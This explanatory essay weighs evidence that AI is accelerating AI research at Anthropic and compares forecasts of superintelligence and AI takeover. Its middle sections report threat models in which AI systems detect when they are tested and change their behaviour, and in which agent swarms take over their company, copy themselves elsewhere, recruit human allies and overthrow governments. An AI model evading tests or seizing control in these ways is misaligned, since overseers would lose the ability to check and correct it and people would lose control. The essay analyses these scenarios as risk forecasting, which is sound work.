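In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

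The exact number matters because, under its safety policy, Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning sign. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

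METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the threshold.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Most of its other reasons for the 80% estimate are in the evidence that Anthropic removed.

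If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the speed of progress, AI alone makes progress about 2^0.8, or 1.7, times as fast. The other causes would make it about 1.15 times as fast, and the two factors multiply to give 2.

People still direct most of this help. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". METR also saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next twelve months. Globaia adds that METR changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work.

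### From a doubled pace to a labour uplift

Cotra used the result to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. The calculation has three steps, and each depends on an assumption about how AI research works.

AI's capability depends on effective compute, the product of training computation and software quality. Suppose that each used to double twice a year, so effective compute doubled four times a year. If that pace has doubled, effective compute now doubles eight times a year. Training computation still contributes only two of these doublings, because its growth hasn't sped up, so software must contribute six, which means it is improving three times as fast as before. If software had been responsible for two thirds of earlier progress instead of half, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 times, because both the size of the acceleration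 and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Software progress in turn requires both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important and combine in the simplest standard way:

*pace of software progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)*

If computing power stays on its earlier trend, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in software progress. Doubling the pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

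The last step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Growth in staff and computing power used to make up for this, but Anthropic isn't hiring any faster than before, so AI has to provide more and more help to maintain the faster pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10 after several months of faster progress, but calls this very uncertain.

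A tenfold uplift is a much stronger claim than it may sound, because it means that researchers do everything ten times faster, including reading, thinking and talking to each other. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less than this because of crowding.

The second step matters most. If labour had a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5, the uplift before the last step would be between 3.5 and 7.4. If labour provided only a third of the returns, as Ho and Whitfill inferred from companies' budgets, it would be between 8 and 27. If extra labour can't easily substitute for experiments, no uplift may be enough to triple the pace of software progress. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour could at most double it.

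### Do researchers report a tenfold uplift?

Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff of about twelvefold uplift. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that staff answered polls in an internal chat by choosing an emoji for how much the latest model sped up their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

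Earlier surveys suggest that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In a survey METR (2026) published in May 2026, respondents typically said that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that in March 2025 it had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. But in an experiment METR ran at about that time, experienced programmers took 20% longer to complete tasks with AI tools from February to June 2025 than without them (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The survey and the experiment involved different people and measured different things, but the contrast is a reason to distrust large self-reported gains.

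AI tools have improved greatly since then, but when METR tried to repeat the experiment, many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those programmers may well be the ones who gain most from it, which would make the experiment underestimate the benefit. METR (2026) thought that programmers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026, but that its data gave very weak evidence of how much more.

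In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had also judged that Anthropic's own survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them. The summary of the survey had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

Counting code is a way to estimate the speedup without asking people for their opinion. Anthropic reported that its contributors completed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from this that coding tools alone made researchers more than twice as productive. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

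Uplift can also be measured by how much faster staff would have to work to make up for losing AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines uplift as fourfold when a company would be equally happy with its AI tools or with no AI and technical staff who got four hours of work done in every hour. Before METR's report, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood piece, thought a fourfold uplift was very unlikely.

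Tadepalli applied this test to an uplift of 7, which he had used in an earlier article supporting METR's findings. Under his assumptions, a company with that uplift would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than its best AI models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3.

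The OpenAI figure underestimates AI's total contribution, because the researchers compared the latest AI with an older model rather than with no AI. They also worked at a different company from the Anthropic staff. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with an uplift of 10 or 12. The Anthropic polls therefore add little support to Cotra's estimate, which depends mainly on METR's measurement and the assumptions in the calculation.

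### Did computing power for experiments cause much of it?

Cotra's calculation assumes that computing power for experiments stayed on its earlier trend, but Tadepalli argues that it almost certainly didn't. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train new models, but not in the computation used to test ideas. If AI lets researchers produce many more ideas, a sensible company will give them more chips to test them.

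The labour uplift needed for faster software progress then falls sharply. With Cotra's formula, but leaving out the allowance for ideas becoming harder to find, it would be:

| Computing power for experiments | Uplift if software progress is 2 times as fast | Uplift if it is 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| On its earlier trend | 4 | 9 |
| Twice the earlier trend | 2 | 4.5 |
| Rises as much as labour | 2 | 3 |

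An uplift of 2 or 3 is much closer to what people reported in METR's survey. So the acceleration could be real even if the estimates in Anthropic's staff polls were far too high.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides the credit between AI and computing power. It uses Greenblatt's version of the formula, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, so if a company increases both by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up. Dividing METR's 80% in these proportions gives 44% to AI and 36% to computing power, leaving 20% for other causes.

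This division assumes that each extra chip costs the same as the last, but Anthropic would have to buy scarce chips or take them from customers and training. If extra computing power becomes expensive quickly enough, the company uses less of it and AI deserves more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional unit of computing power rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of the amount used. He has no figures for how many chips Anthropic moved to experiments, so his argument is about what the company should have done.

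The extra chips may also not be a separate cause. By Tadepalli's account, Anthropic would have moved them because AI had made its researchers more productive. If so, much of the acceleration wouldn't have happened without AI, and in that sense METR could still be right to attribute most of it to AI.

The distinction matters for forecasting, however. A company can shift chips from other uses to experiments only until it runs out, and then it has to wait for new ones. If the acceleration needed those chips, it is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. In that case, limiting the computing power available for experiments, as Tadepalli wants regulation to do, could also slow AI progress more than METR's figures suggest.

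### Does more automation mean faster progress?

If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development everywhere, other leading companies should have seen a similar effect. Tadepalli finds that Google DeepMind's results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic.

He also sees Google DeepMind's recent success as evidence against a large uplift from AI. He had stopped counting the lab as a serious competitor because he expected better internal models to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. If such models were decisive, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind, but its newest models compete well with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He accepts that it may still be behind on unreleased models. A company can also catch up by spending more or copying others' ideas, so while the comparison is evidence that AI isn't the deciding factor in the race,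 AI could still be a considerable help.

Automating tasks also doesn't necessarily make progress faster. Globaia summarises an example from Anthropic, which divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of the work Claude did in each. In March 2026, Claude led 1% of the work, meaning it did most of a task and a person approved the result. By August, it led 26%, and no part of the work was fully automated.

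Even if Claude had done that 26% instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, the work would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast overall. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helped with most of the remaining tasks, or smaller, if the pace of research depends on the tasks that people still do. In Epoch AI's map of 62 research tasks, people still decide what to work on, how to allocate computing power and which models to release.

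METR's assessment partly avoids this problem because METR measured improvement in the finished models. The problem applies more strongly to METR's guess about the cause. A company can automate many tasks and see faster progress in the same year, even if automation didn't cause most of the speedup.

### Why an explosion is only moderately more likely

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than previously expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until AI is superintelligent.

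If METR is right, AI already helps researchers more than Davidson expected and is improving faster than he expected. Both bring full automation closer.

An explosion depends on a loop with three stages. More capable AI does more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. Measure capability by effective compute, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be the number of doublings that one doubling produces at each stage. With a fixed number of chips, a simple model of the loop keeps accelerating if

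*a × b × c > 1*

Suppose *a* is 2, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8. The product is 0.8 and progress fades. If new evidence raises the estimate of *a* to 3, the product is 1.2 and progress accelerates. But if a shortage of computing power for experiments later lowers *b* to 0.3, the product is 0.72 and progress fades again. Strong evidence about one stage is therefore not enough to show that progress through the whole loop will keep accelerating.

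Davidson changed his mind most about *a*. Anthropic's scores rose only about as much in one year as they would have in two at the old pace, yet useful research labour grew much more than he would have expected from that.

Davidson (2026) raised his estimate of *b* only slightly. In the first version of his analysis, he wrote that the report rules out strong claims about computing power holding research back, because progress had doubled even though the growth of computing power hadn't accelerated. Six days later he had softened this to say that the report counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps. It doesn't test the more plausible view that limited computing power caps progress at several times today's pace, because Anthropic hasn't reached such a pace. The report also can't show how well researchers would find new algorithms if their training runs stopped getting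 larger.

The estimate of *c* rises a little if some of the acceleration happened because AI progress became easier. Someone who denies that AI caused much of the acceleration still has to explain why Anthropic's progress became faster. If neither AI labour nor any other input grew unusually quickly, the same effort must have produced more progress, so *c* is higher than it seemed.

Davidson makes an exception for the case where hiring or computing power for experiments also sped up significantly, and Tadepalli's objection fits this exception exactly. If Anthropic greatly increased its computing power for experiments, a reader of METR's report has less reason to raise the estimate of any stage. The missing figures on experiments are therefore unusually important.

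Tadepalli has another objection to treating the report as evidence for superintelligence. Even if AI fully automates AI research, it may need data from other fields before it can surpass human experts in them. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often expect this step to cause the delay, and METR's report has no evidence about it. The tests in the index cover more than AI research, but most have clear right answers, so they provide little evidence about AI's ability to do work such as management or diplomacy.

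### Longer tasks

METR published a different measure of progress on 20 November. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

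This supports the finding that AI is improving quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the pace recently doubled. According to Globaia, METR's earlier measurements, which ended in April 2026, showed the horizon doubling every 129 days, or about 4.2 months, since 2023. The new rate is only about 18% faster. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks. It also covers only public models, while much of the evidence for acceleration at Anthropic comes from unreleased ones.

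Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure. At the current rate, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a month of work, about 170 hours, in less than ten months. To measure that, METR would need many tasks that take skilled people a month, and would have to pay people to attempt them. Measurements were already unreliable above 16 hours with METR's previous set of tasks.

The 27-hour horizon applies to largely software-related tasks with answers that METR can check. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are harder to score, but there is no comparable time horizon for those tasks. Much of AI research is hard to score in this way. A researcher who chooses a direction for the next six months may not learn until the end whether it was a good choice, and a model that can write a month's worth of correct code might still choose a bad direction.

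## When could a point of no return arrive, according to each side?

Few forecasters date the point of no return directly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz did in November 2026, when he wrote that humanity could realistically pass it during 2027, but probably won't. Most others forecast a related event, such as an AI takeover, superintelligence or the automation of AI research, and many of these forecasts apply only if developers don't slow down. Researchers who doubt that runaway AI is near give later dates, or think a date matters less than how well society can absorb shocks.

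### From an intelligence explosion to loss of control

Paul Christiano gave his forecast in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 and in his interview with Patel a week later. He had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen.

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do now. He added, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, that anyone who tried to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Nobody could undo such a takeover, so the point of no return must come at or before it. Since Christiano gives a 10% chance of a takeover within a year, he should give at least a 10% chance of passing the point of no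 return within that year. The second probability could be higher, because people might lose their last chance in 2027 to prevent a takeover that they see only in 2028.

Christiano's takeover scenario begins inside an AI company. As AI does more of the company's research, the quantity and quality of research labour rise quickly. In a scenario that Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, AI then goes from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. Christiano thinks the company will quite likely lose control of its AI at some point in this process. Its tests may not reveal the loss, because AI systems can already detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. He also thinks that no current method of making AI do what people intend is more likely than not to work on a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems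 will solve this problem themselves during the intelligence explosion.

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises how a swarm of AI agents inside a company could gain effective control over it and copy itself to computers elsewhere. Billions of superhuman copies could then take control of the internet's infrastructure, and later overthrow the US government. Christiano expects such systems to recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government tried to shut the systems down, ordinary people might not know whether AI, the government or a technology company had caused the trouble.

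This route requires AI to deal well with people and institutions, a skill it can't practise as easily as programming. Christiano argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be too capable for people to compete with or control. The one-year forecast depends heavily on this claim, and developers would struggle to test it safely before such a system existed.

Stopping halfway is also difficult, because if a company halted its work for safety reasons, an adversary could steal its models or methods and carry on. Christiano told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. He thinks fixing the companies' security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve.

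If superintelligence were a year away, a fix that takes 12 months would have to start immediately, and one that takes six months would have to start within six months. This is why Christiano says that "our brakes are not good enough" and wants developers to slow down before they see a danger that would justify slowing down.

### What Christiano's percentages refer to

Christiano's 10% estimate accounts for the chance that developers might slow down or take precautions. If they instead develop AI as fast as possible, he thinks the risk of a takeover within a year is significantly higher. Over three years at that pace, he calls the risk "something like a coin flip". He hopes governments will intervene and reduce it.

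Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, reports another of his figures, a chance of maybe 20% that misaligned AI will prevent people from living normally within a year. This includes collateral damage as well as death and enslavement, so it can be higher than the chance of a takeover. (Wilkins also objects that someone who believed this would not stay on the board of an AI company. That is a reasonable question about Christiano's choices, but it has little bearing on whether the forecast is right.)

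His one in three chance of superintelligence within a year assumes that developers don't slow down. The 10% figure rests on a different assumption about what developers will do, so dividing it by one third to get 30% doesn't give his estimate of the chance that superintelligence would take over.

### How far he has moved since 2018

In 2023, Christiano told Patel that powerful AI had a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. The 15% averages 2.5% a year over six years. His new estimate of the chance that superintelligence arrives in a single year is about 13 times as high, although the two forecasts may not describe exactly the same event.

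Constantin reports that Christiano was influenced by METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and by hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month. METR's report can't be the whole explanation, because Christiano already saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term by September, two months before the report appeared, as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

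The largest departure from his 2018 view concerns the economy. World output is still growing at its usual pace, so a takeover by November 2027 would almost certainly come before output had doubled within a four-year period, which would make it a fast takeoff by his own test. It would probably also come before the year of 10% growth that, in 2021, he expected to precede any catastrophe.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks Christiano might have given a remarkably similar account in 2016, except for the timing. AI's abilities could still rise smoothly, with AI systems taking over research from people step by step. But people would get less warning, because the new forecast lacks the years of rapid growth in which governments could have prepared. Christiano himself sees very little chance that so fast a transition would look smooth.

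He hasn't entirely abandoned the gradual view. He still puts the odds at two to one against superintelligence within a year, even without a slowdown, and he told his audience in Toronto that much of the risk lies further in the future.

### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. This was the earliest forecast in the AI Futures Project. By 10 November, every forecaster in the group thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which could do all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

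METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. Its figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario about an intelligence explosion. The group used several methods to turn this acceleration into a date, with results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

The simplest method extends in a straight line the recent gains in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. It assumes that automation does not accelerate progress further. The line reaches the SAR threshold in July or September 2027, depending on whether the group allows for uncertainty in the inputs.

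A similar extrapolation, from Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research Claude does, gives a date of late 2027. It also ignores any further speed-up from automation, which could make the date too late. But the date could just as easily be too early, because companies tend to automate the easiest tasks first, and the remaining ones may take much longer to automate than the trend suggests.

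The latest date, mid-2028, comes from the labour uplift that staff report. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain the method as they first used it for programming. They subtract 1 from the uplift, since an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, if AI makes staff 3 times as fast and the threshold is 33 times, the remainder has to grow from 2 to 32. That takes four doublings, or 16 months if the remainder doubles every four months.

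The estimated date changes fairly little if staff exaggerate how much AI speeds them up. If AI really makes them only twice as fast, the remainder starts at 1 instead of 2, and the extra doubling delays the date by four months. An error in the doubling time changes the date more. If the remainder doubles every eight months instead of every four, the wait grows from 16 months to 32.

Another method combines uplift with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each new point on the index seems to multiply uplift by a larger factor than earlier points did. The method extends this trend, so if a point used to raise uplift by 5% and now raises it by 10%, that percentage keeps growing at the same rate. The resulting date is December 2027 if the staff's reports are accurate, and July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago.

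The group also used a simple model by Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year and therefore an SAR in 2027. This result applies only if a software-only intelligence explosion happens, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that one will.

The February 2027 date comes from the group's existing model of AI progress, which generates many possible histories under different assumptions. The group kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and half of these reach an SAR by February 2027. This is earlier than the straight-line estimate because the model includes further automation, and because AI in the remaining histories typically already had the research taste of an average researcher in September. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the dates moved later, because this selected histories in which AI's contribution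 grew more slowly than in most of those first kept.

This earliest date deserves the least trust. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance. When events depart that far from a model's predictions, its structure may be wrong, and selecting the few histories that fit won't correct that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

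The agreement among the other methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic. If extra computing power for experiments caused much of the company's acceleration, several of the dates are too early. The results do support the narrower conclusion that AI could take over most AI research, even without a runaway process, if Anthropic's recent trends continue for another year or so. Cotra found that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

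### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considers the evidence for such a compounding process too weak. He discussed it with Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November. Patel summarises their main disagreement as the chance, before 2029, of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. (In the conversation, Erdil says 10–20% over the next three years, which is slightly lower and covers a longer period.)

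Erdil says the difference comes mainly from the software-only explosion. This explosion would have to continue through many tenfold improvements before running out, with little new real data, and compress perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Estimates of the returns to research are too close to 1 to rule this out, but too uncertain to make it the obvious outcome, so Erdil's caution is reasonable.

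Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, though he says it could take until 2028 or 2029. After that, he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot. Current systems need far more data than people do to learn a skill, and he expects this and other weaknesses to disappear fairly quickly as research speeds up. Unless companies slow down substantially, he thinks misaligned AI systems will probably be in charge in a couple of years. He said this to correct Patel, who had suggested that he expected everyone to be dead within a few years.

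Erdil thinks full automation is most likely a long way off, with a median date of 2040, but he gives a 20% chance to an explosion before 2029. He also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

The two sides also disagree about how much the behavior of current AI systems, which mostly treat people well, reveals about future systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people. Someone can expect an intelligence explosion and still consider a takeover unlikely if they find this evidence reassuring, while someone who doesn't may worry even about a slow takeoff.

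Patel reports that both men see no huge difference between their probabilities, and that they ended up agreeing on more than he expected. The difference does seem small for the purpose of deciding whether to prepare. A government that learned of a 20% chance of such an explosion within about two years would have nearly as much reason to make plans as if the chance were 50%.

### Is mathematics a preview of AI research?

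In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and considers it plausible as early as 2027. He thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is only a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

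AI's progress in mathematics did much to change his mind. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's system solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions, in 88 hours.

Toby Ord replies that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics as well as settle conjectures, while an AI company mainly wants a training method that works, whether or not anyone understands why. Persistent searching and a talent for combining known ideas may therefore be enough to find one. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Others had already worked on attention,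 its central mechanism, before researchers published the design in 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

Patel's analogy is persuasive about coming up with ideas but less so about testing them. A computer can check many proofs with little computation, but testing a new training method often takes scarce chips. The analogy works best for improvements that already show up in small experiments.

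Mowshowitz is somewhat more cautious than Patel or the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and if nobody slows down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal case rather than a possibility. Small differences in how quickly growth accelerates can shift the date considerably, so he thinks a plan is equally bad whether it works only if the crucial events happen in 2027 or assumes they won't.

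### Institutions instead of a date

The best-known alternative to all these forecasts is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that acts on its own and may become superintelligent.

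Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) update this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that how quickly people and organisations change will determine the pace of the transformation. In medicine, for instance, AI may soon propose many new drugs, but clinical trials would still take years. Optimists about superintelligence tend to overlook the trials, while defenders of existing institutions often point them out and go no further. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out whether trials can safely be sped up.

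They take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously, but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first experiments with open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote, which is direct evidence that those agents couldn't yet replace researchers. They plan to repeat the experiments as models improve. One possible reply, based on Patel's argument, is that a company doesn't need AI to write good papers if the AI can find training methods that measurably work.

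Kapoor and colleagues don't give a date for a point of no return. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Better resilience could delay the point of no return or remove it, because people could still limit the damage after dangerous AI existed. For example, if hospitals could run without the internet for a month, people would have much more time to respond to an attack on computer networks.

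Slow institutions are weaker protection against the takeover Christiano describes. A hospital can refuse to buy an AI system, and a regulator can delay a drug, but AI agents that seize control of the company that built them don't need anyone to adopt them. Resilience would still help if it made computer networks harder to capture. Kapoor and colleagues disagree most with the people they call technological determinists about whether resilience could hold back a superintelligence.

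### The forecasts side by side

In August 2026, before METR's report, Ryan Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031 and to beat humans at every job around 2033. He also said that once he saw AI research fully automated, he would probably expect AI to beat humans at every job within a year. These statements are compatible. For example, a forecaster might consider five futures equally likely, with AI research fully automated in 2028, 2029, 2030, 2036 or 2045, and AI beating humans at every job 1, 1, 3, 1 or 5 years later, respectively. The median dates are 2030 and 2033, three years apart, but the median gap is one year. Subtracting one forecast date from the other therefore doesn't show how long a takeoff the forecaster expects.

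| Forecaster, 2026 | Event | Probability or date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | about 10% within a year | allows for some slowing or precautions |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | about 50% within three years | fastest possible development |
| Christiano, November | Misaligned AI prevents normal life | about 20% within a year | none stated |
| Christiano, November | Superintelligence | about one third within a year | no slowdown |
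| Lifland and colleagues, November | SAR | likely in 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo, November | Explosion to AI better than any expert | over 50% before 2029 | no substantial slowdown |
| Erdil, November | Explosion to AI better than any expert | about 20% before 2029 | none stated |
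| Erdil, November | Full automation | median 2040 | none stated |
| Patel, November | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030, plausibly 2027 | none stated |
| Mowshowitz, November | SAR | somewhat under 50% in 2027 | none stated |
| Mowshowitz, November | Point of no return | possible but unlikely in 2027 | none stated |
| Greenblatt, August | Full automation of AI research | around 2030–31 | none stated |
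| Greenblatt, August | AI beats humans at every job | median around 2033 | none stated |

Most of these events come before a takeover and wouldn't guarantee one, so Christiano's 10% and the AI Futures Project's 35–65% are compatible.

### Agreement about the present, disagreement about the next steps

None of these forecasters argues for calm on the grounds that progress will be slow. Kapoor and colleagues expect rapid improvement and a turbulent period, and Erdil gives up to a 20% chance to an event that would change almost everything within three years. In 2021, the two sides argued about whether AI would transform the economy before it became dangerous. They now argue mostly about whether AI is about to become able to do the work of AI researchers, and what happens after it can.

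Moderate differences over a few steps can produce very different forecasts. In a hypothetical example, one person gives an 80% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 and, if it does, an 80% chance that an intelligence explosion will quickly follow. Another person gives 50% and 40%. Multiplying each pair puts the chance of both steps happening at 64% for the first person and 20% for the second.

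Kapoor and colleagues mainly doubt that success on checkable tasks will soon extend to open-ended research. Erdil doubts the explosion that Kokotajlo expects to follow. Even after an explosion, people could disagree about whether AI would turn against them and whether it could defeat a well-prepared society.

### Whether to pause

Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now and not to train larger, smarter models until they have better security and can slow down reliably. He admits that few people agree, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic did. Lifland and colleagues would ideally like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Failing that, they want companies to slow development substantially. They expect that companies won't know how to align an SAR in time and that China could probably steal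 the method for training it. Mowshowitz also wants more time, since he hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence in 2027 likely to go well. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, and one argument in his discussion with Kokotajlo is that people still wouldn't understand what was at stake. The two agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available and would put more effort into defences that work despite this.

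## What does a probability of catastrophe by a given date claim, and how can it be tested?

The case for a pause depends partly on how seriously people take numbers such as Paul Christiano's 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year. People judge a weather forecaster by comparing hundreds of forecasts with the weather that followed. The end of human control happens at most once, so people can't test forecasts of it this way. They can still check whether a forecast is clear and consistent with the forecaster's other statements, and look for earlier events that count for or against it.

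### What a complete forecast contains

A complete forecast specifies an event, a deadline and any conditions. It also specifies whether the deadline is for when the catastrophe happens or for when it becomes unavoidable.

Definitions of catastrophe vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* counted extinction as an existential catastrophe, along with a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The institute's *Conditional Trees* asked whether AI would cause the population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. A takeover that leaves most people alive fits Christiano's forecast but might fit neither of these definitions, so the same person could consistently give 10% for a takeover and 2% for extinction. One commenter on *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* thought extinction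 was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

A forecast that assumes "nobody slows down" can be judged only if that condition holds. If companies agree to a long pause in early 2027, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. Readers also need to know whether the date refers to the point of no return or to the catastrophe itself, since someone who expects the point of no return in 2027 may also expect everyone to be alive in 2028.

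Stated in full, Christiano's forecast would be roughly that there is about a 10% chance that AI systems will have permanently taken control from people by mid-November 2027, allowing for the possibility that developers slow down.

### From yearly risk to total risk

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rates in successive years are *h₁*, *h₂* and so on, the total probability after *n* years is

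*P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)*

If the risk of catastrophe is 10% a year, the chance of avoiding one for four years is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the total risk is about 34%. Adding the four annual risks would give 40%, which is too high because the catastrophe can happen only once.

The same 34% can be spread over the four years in very different ways:

| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Risk remaining after two safe years |
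|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 34% | 19% |
| All in the first year | 34% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| All in the third year | 0% | 0% | 34% | 0% | 34% | 34% |
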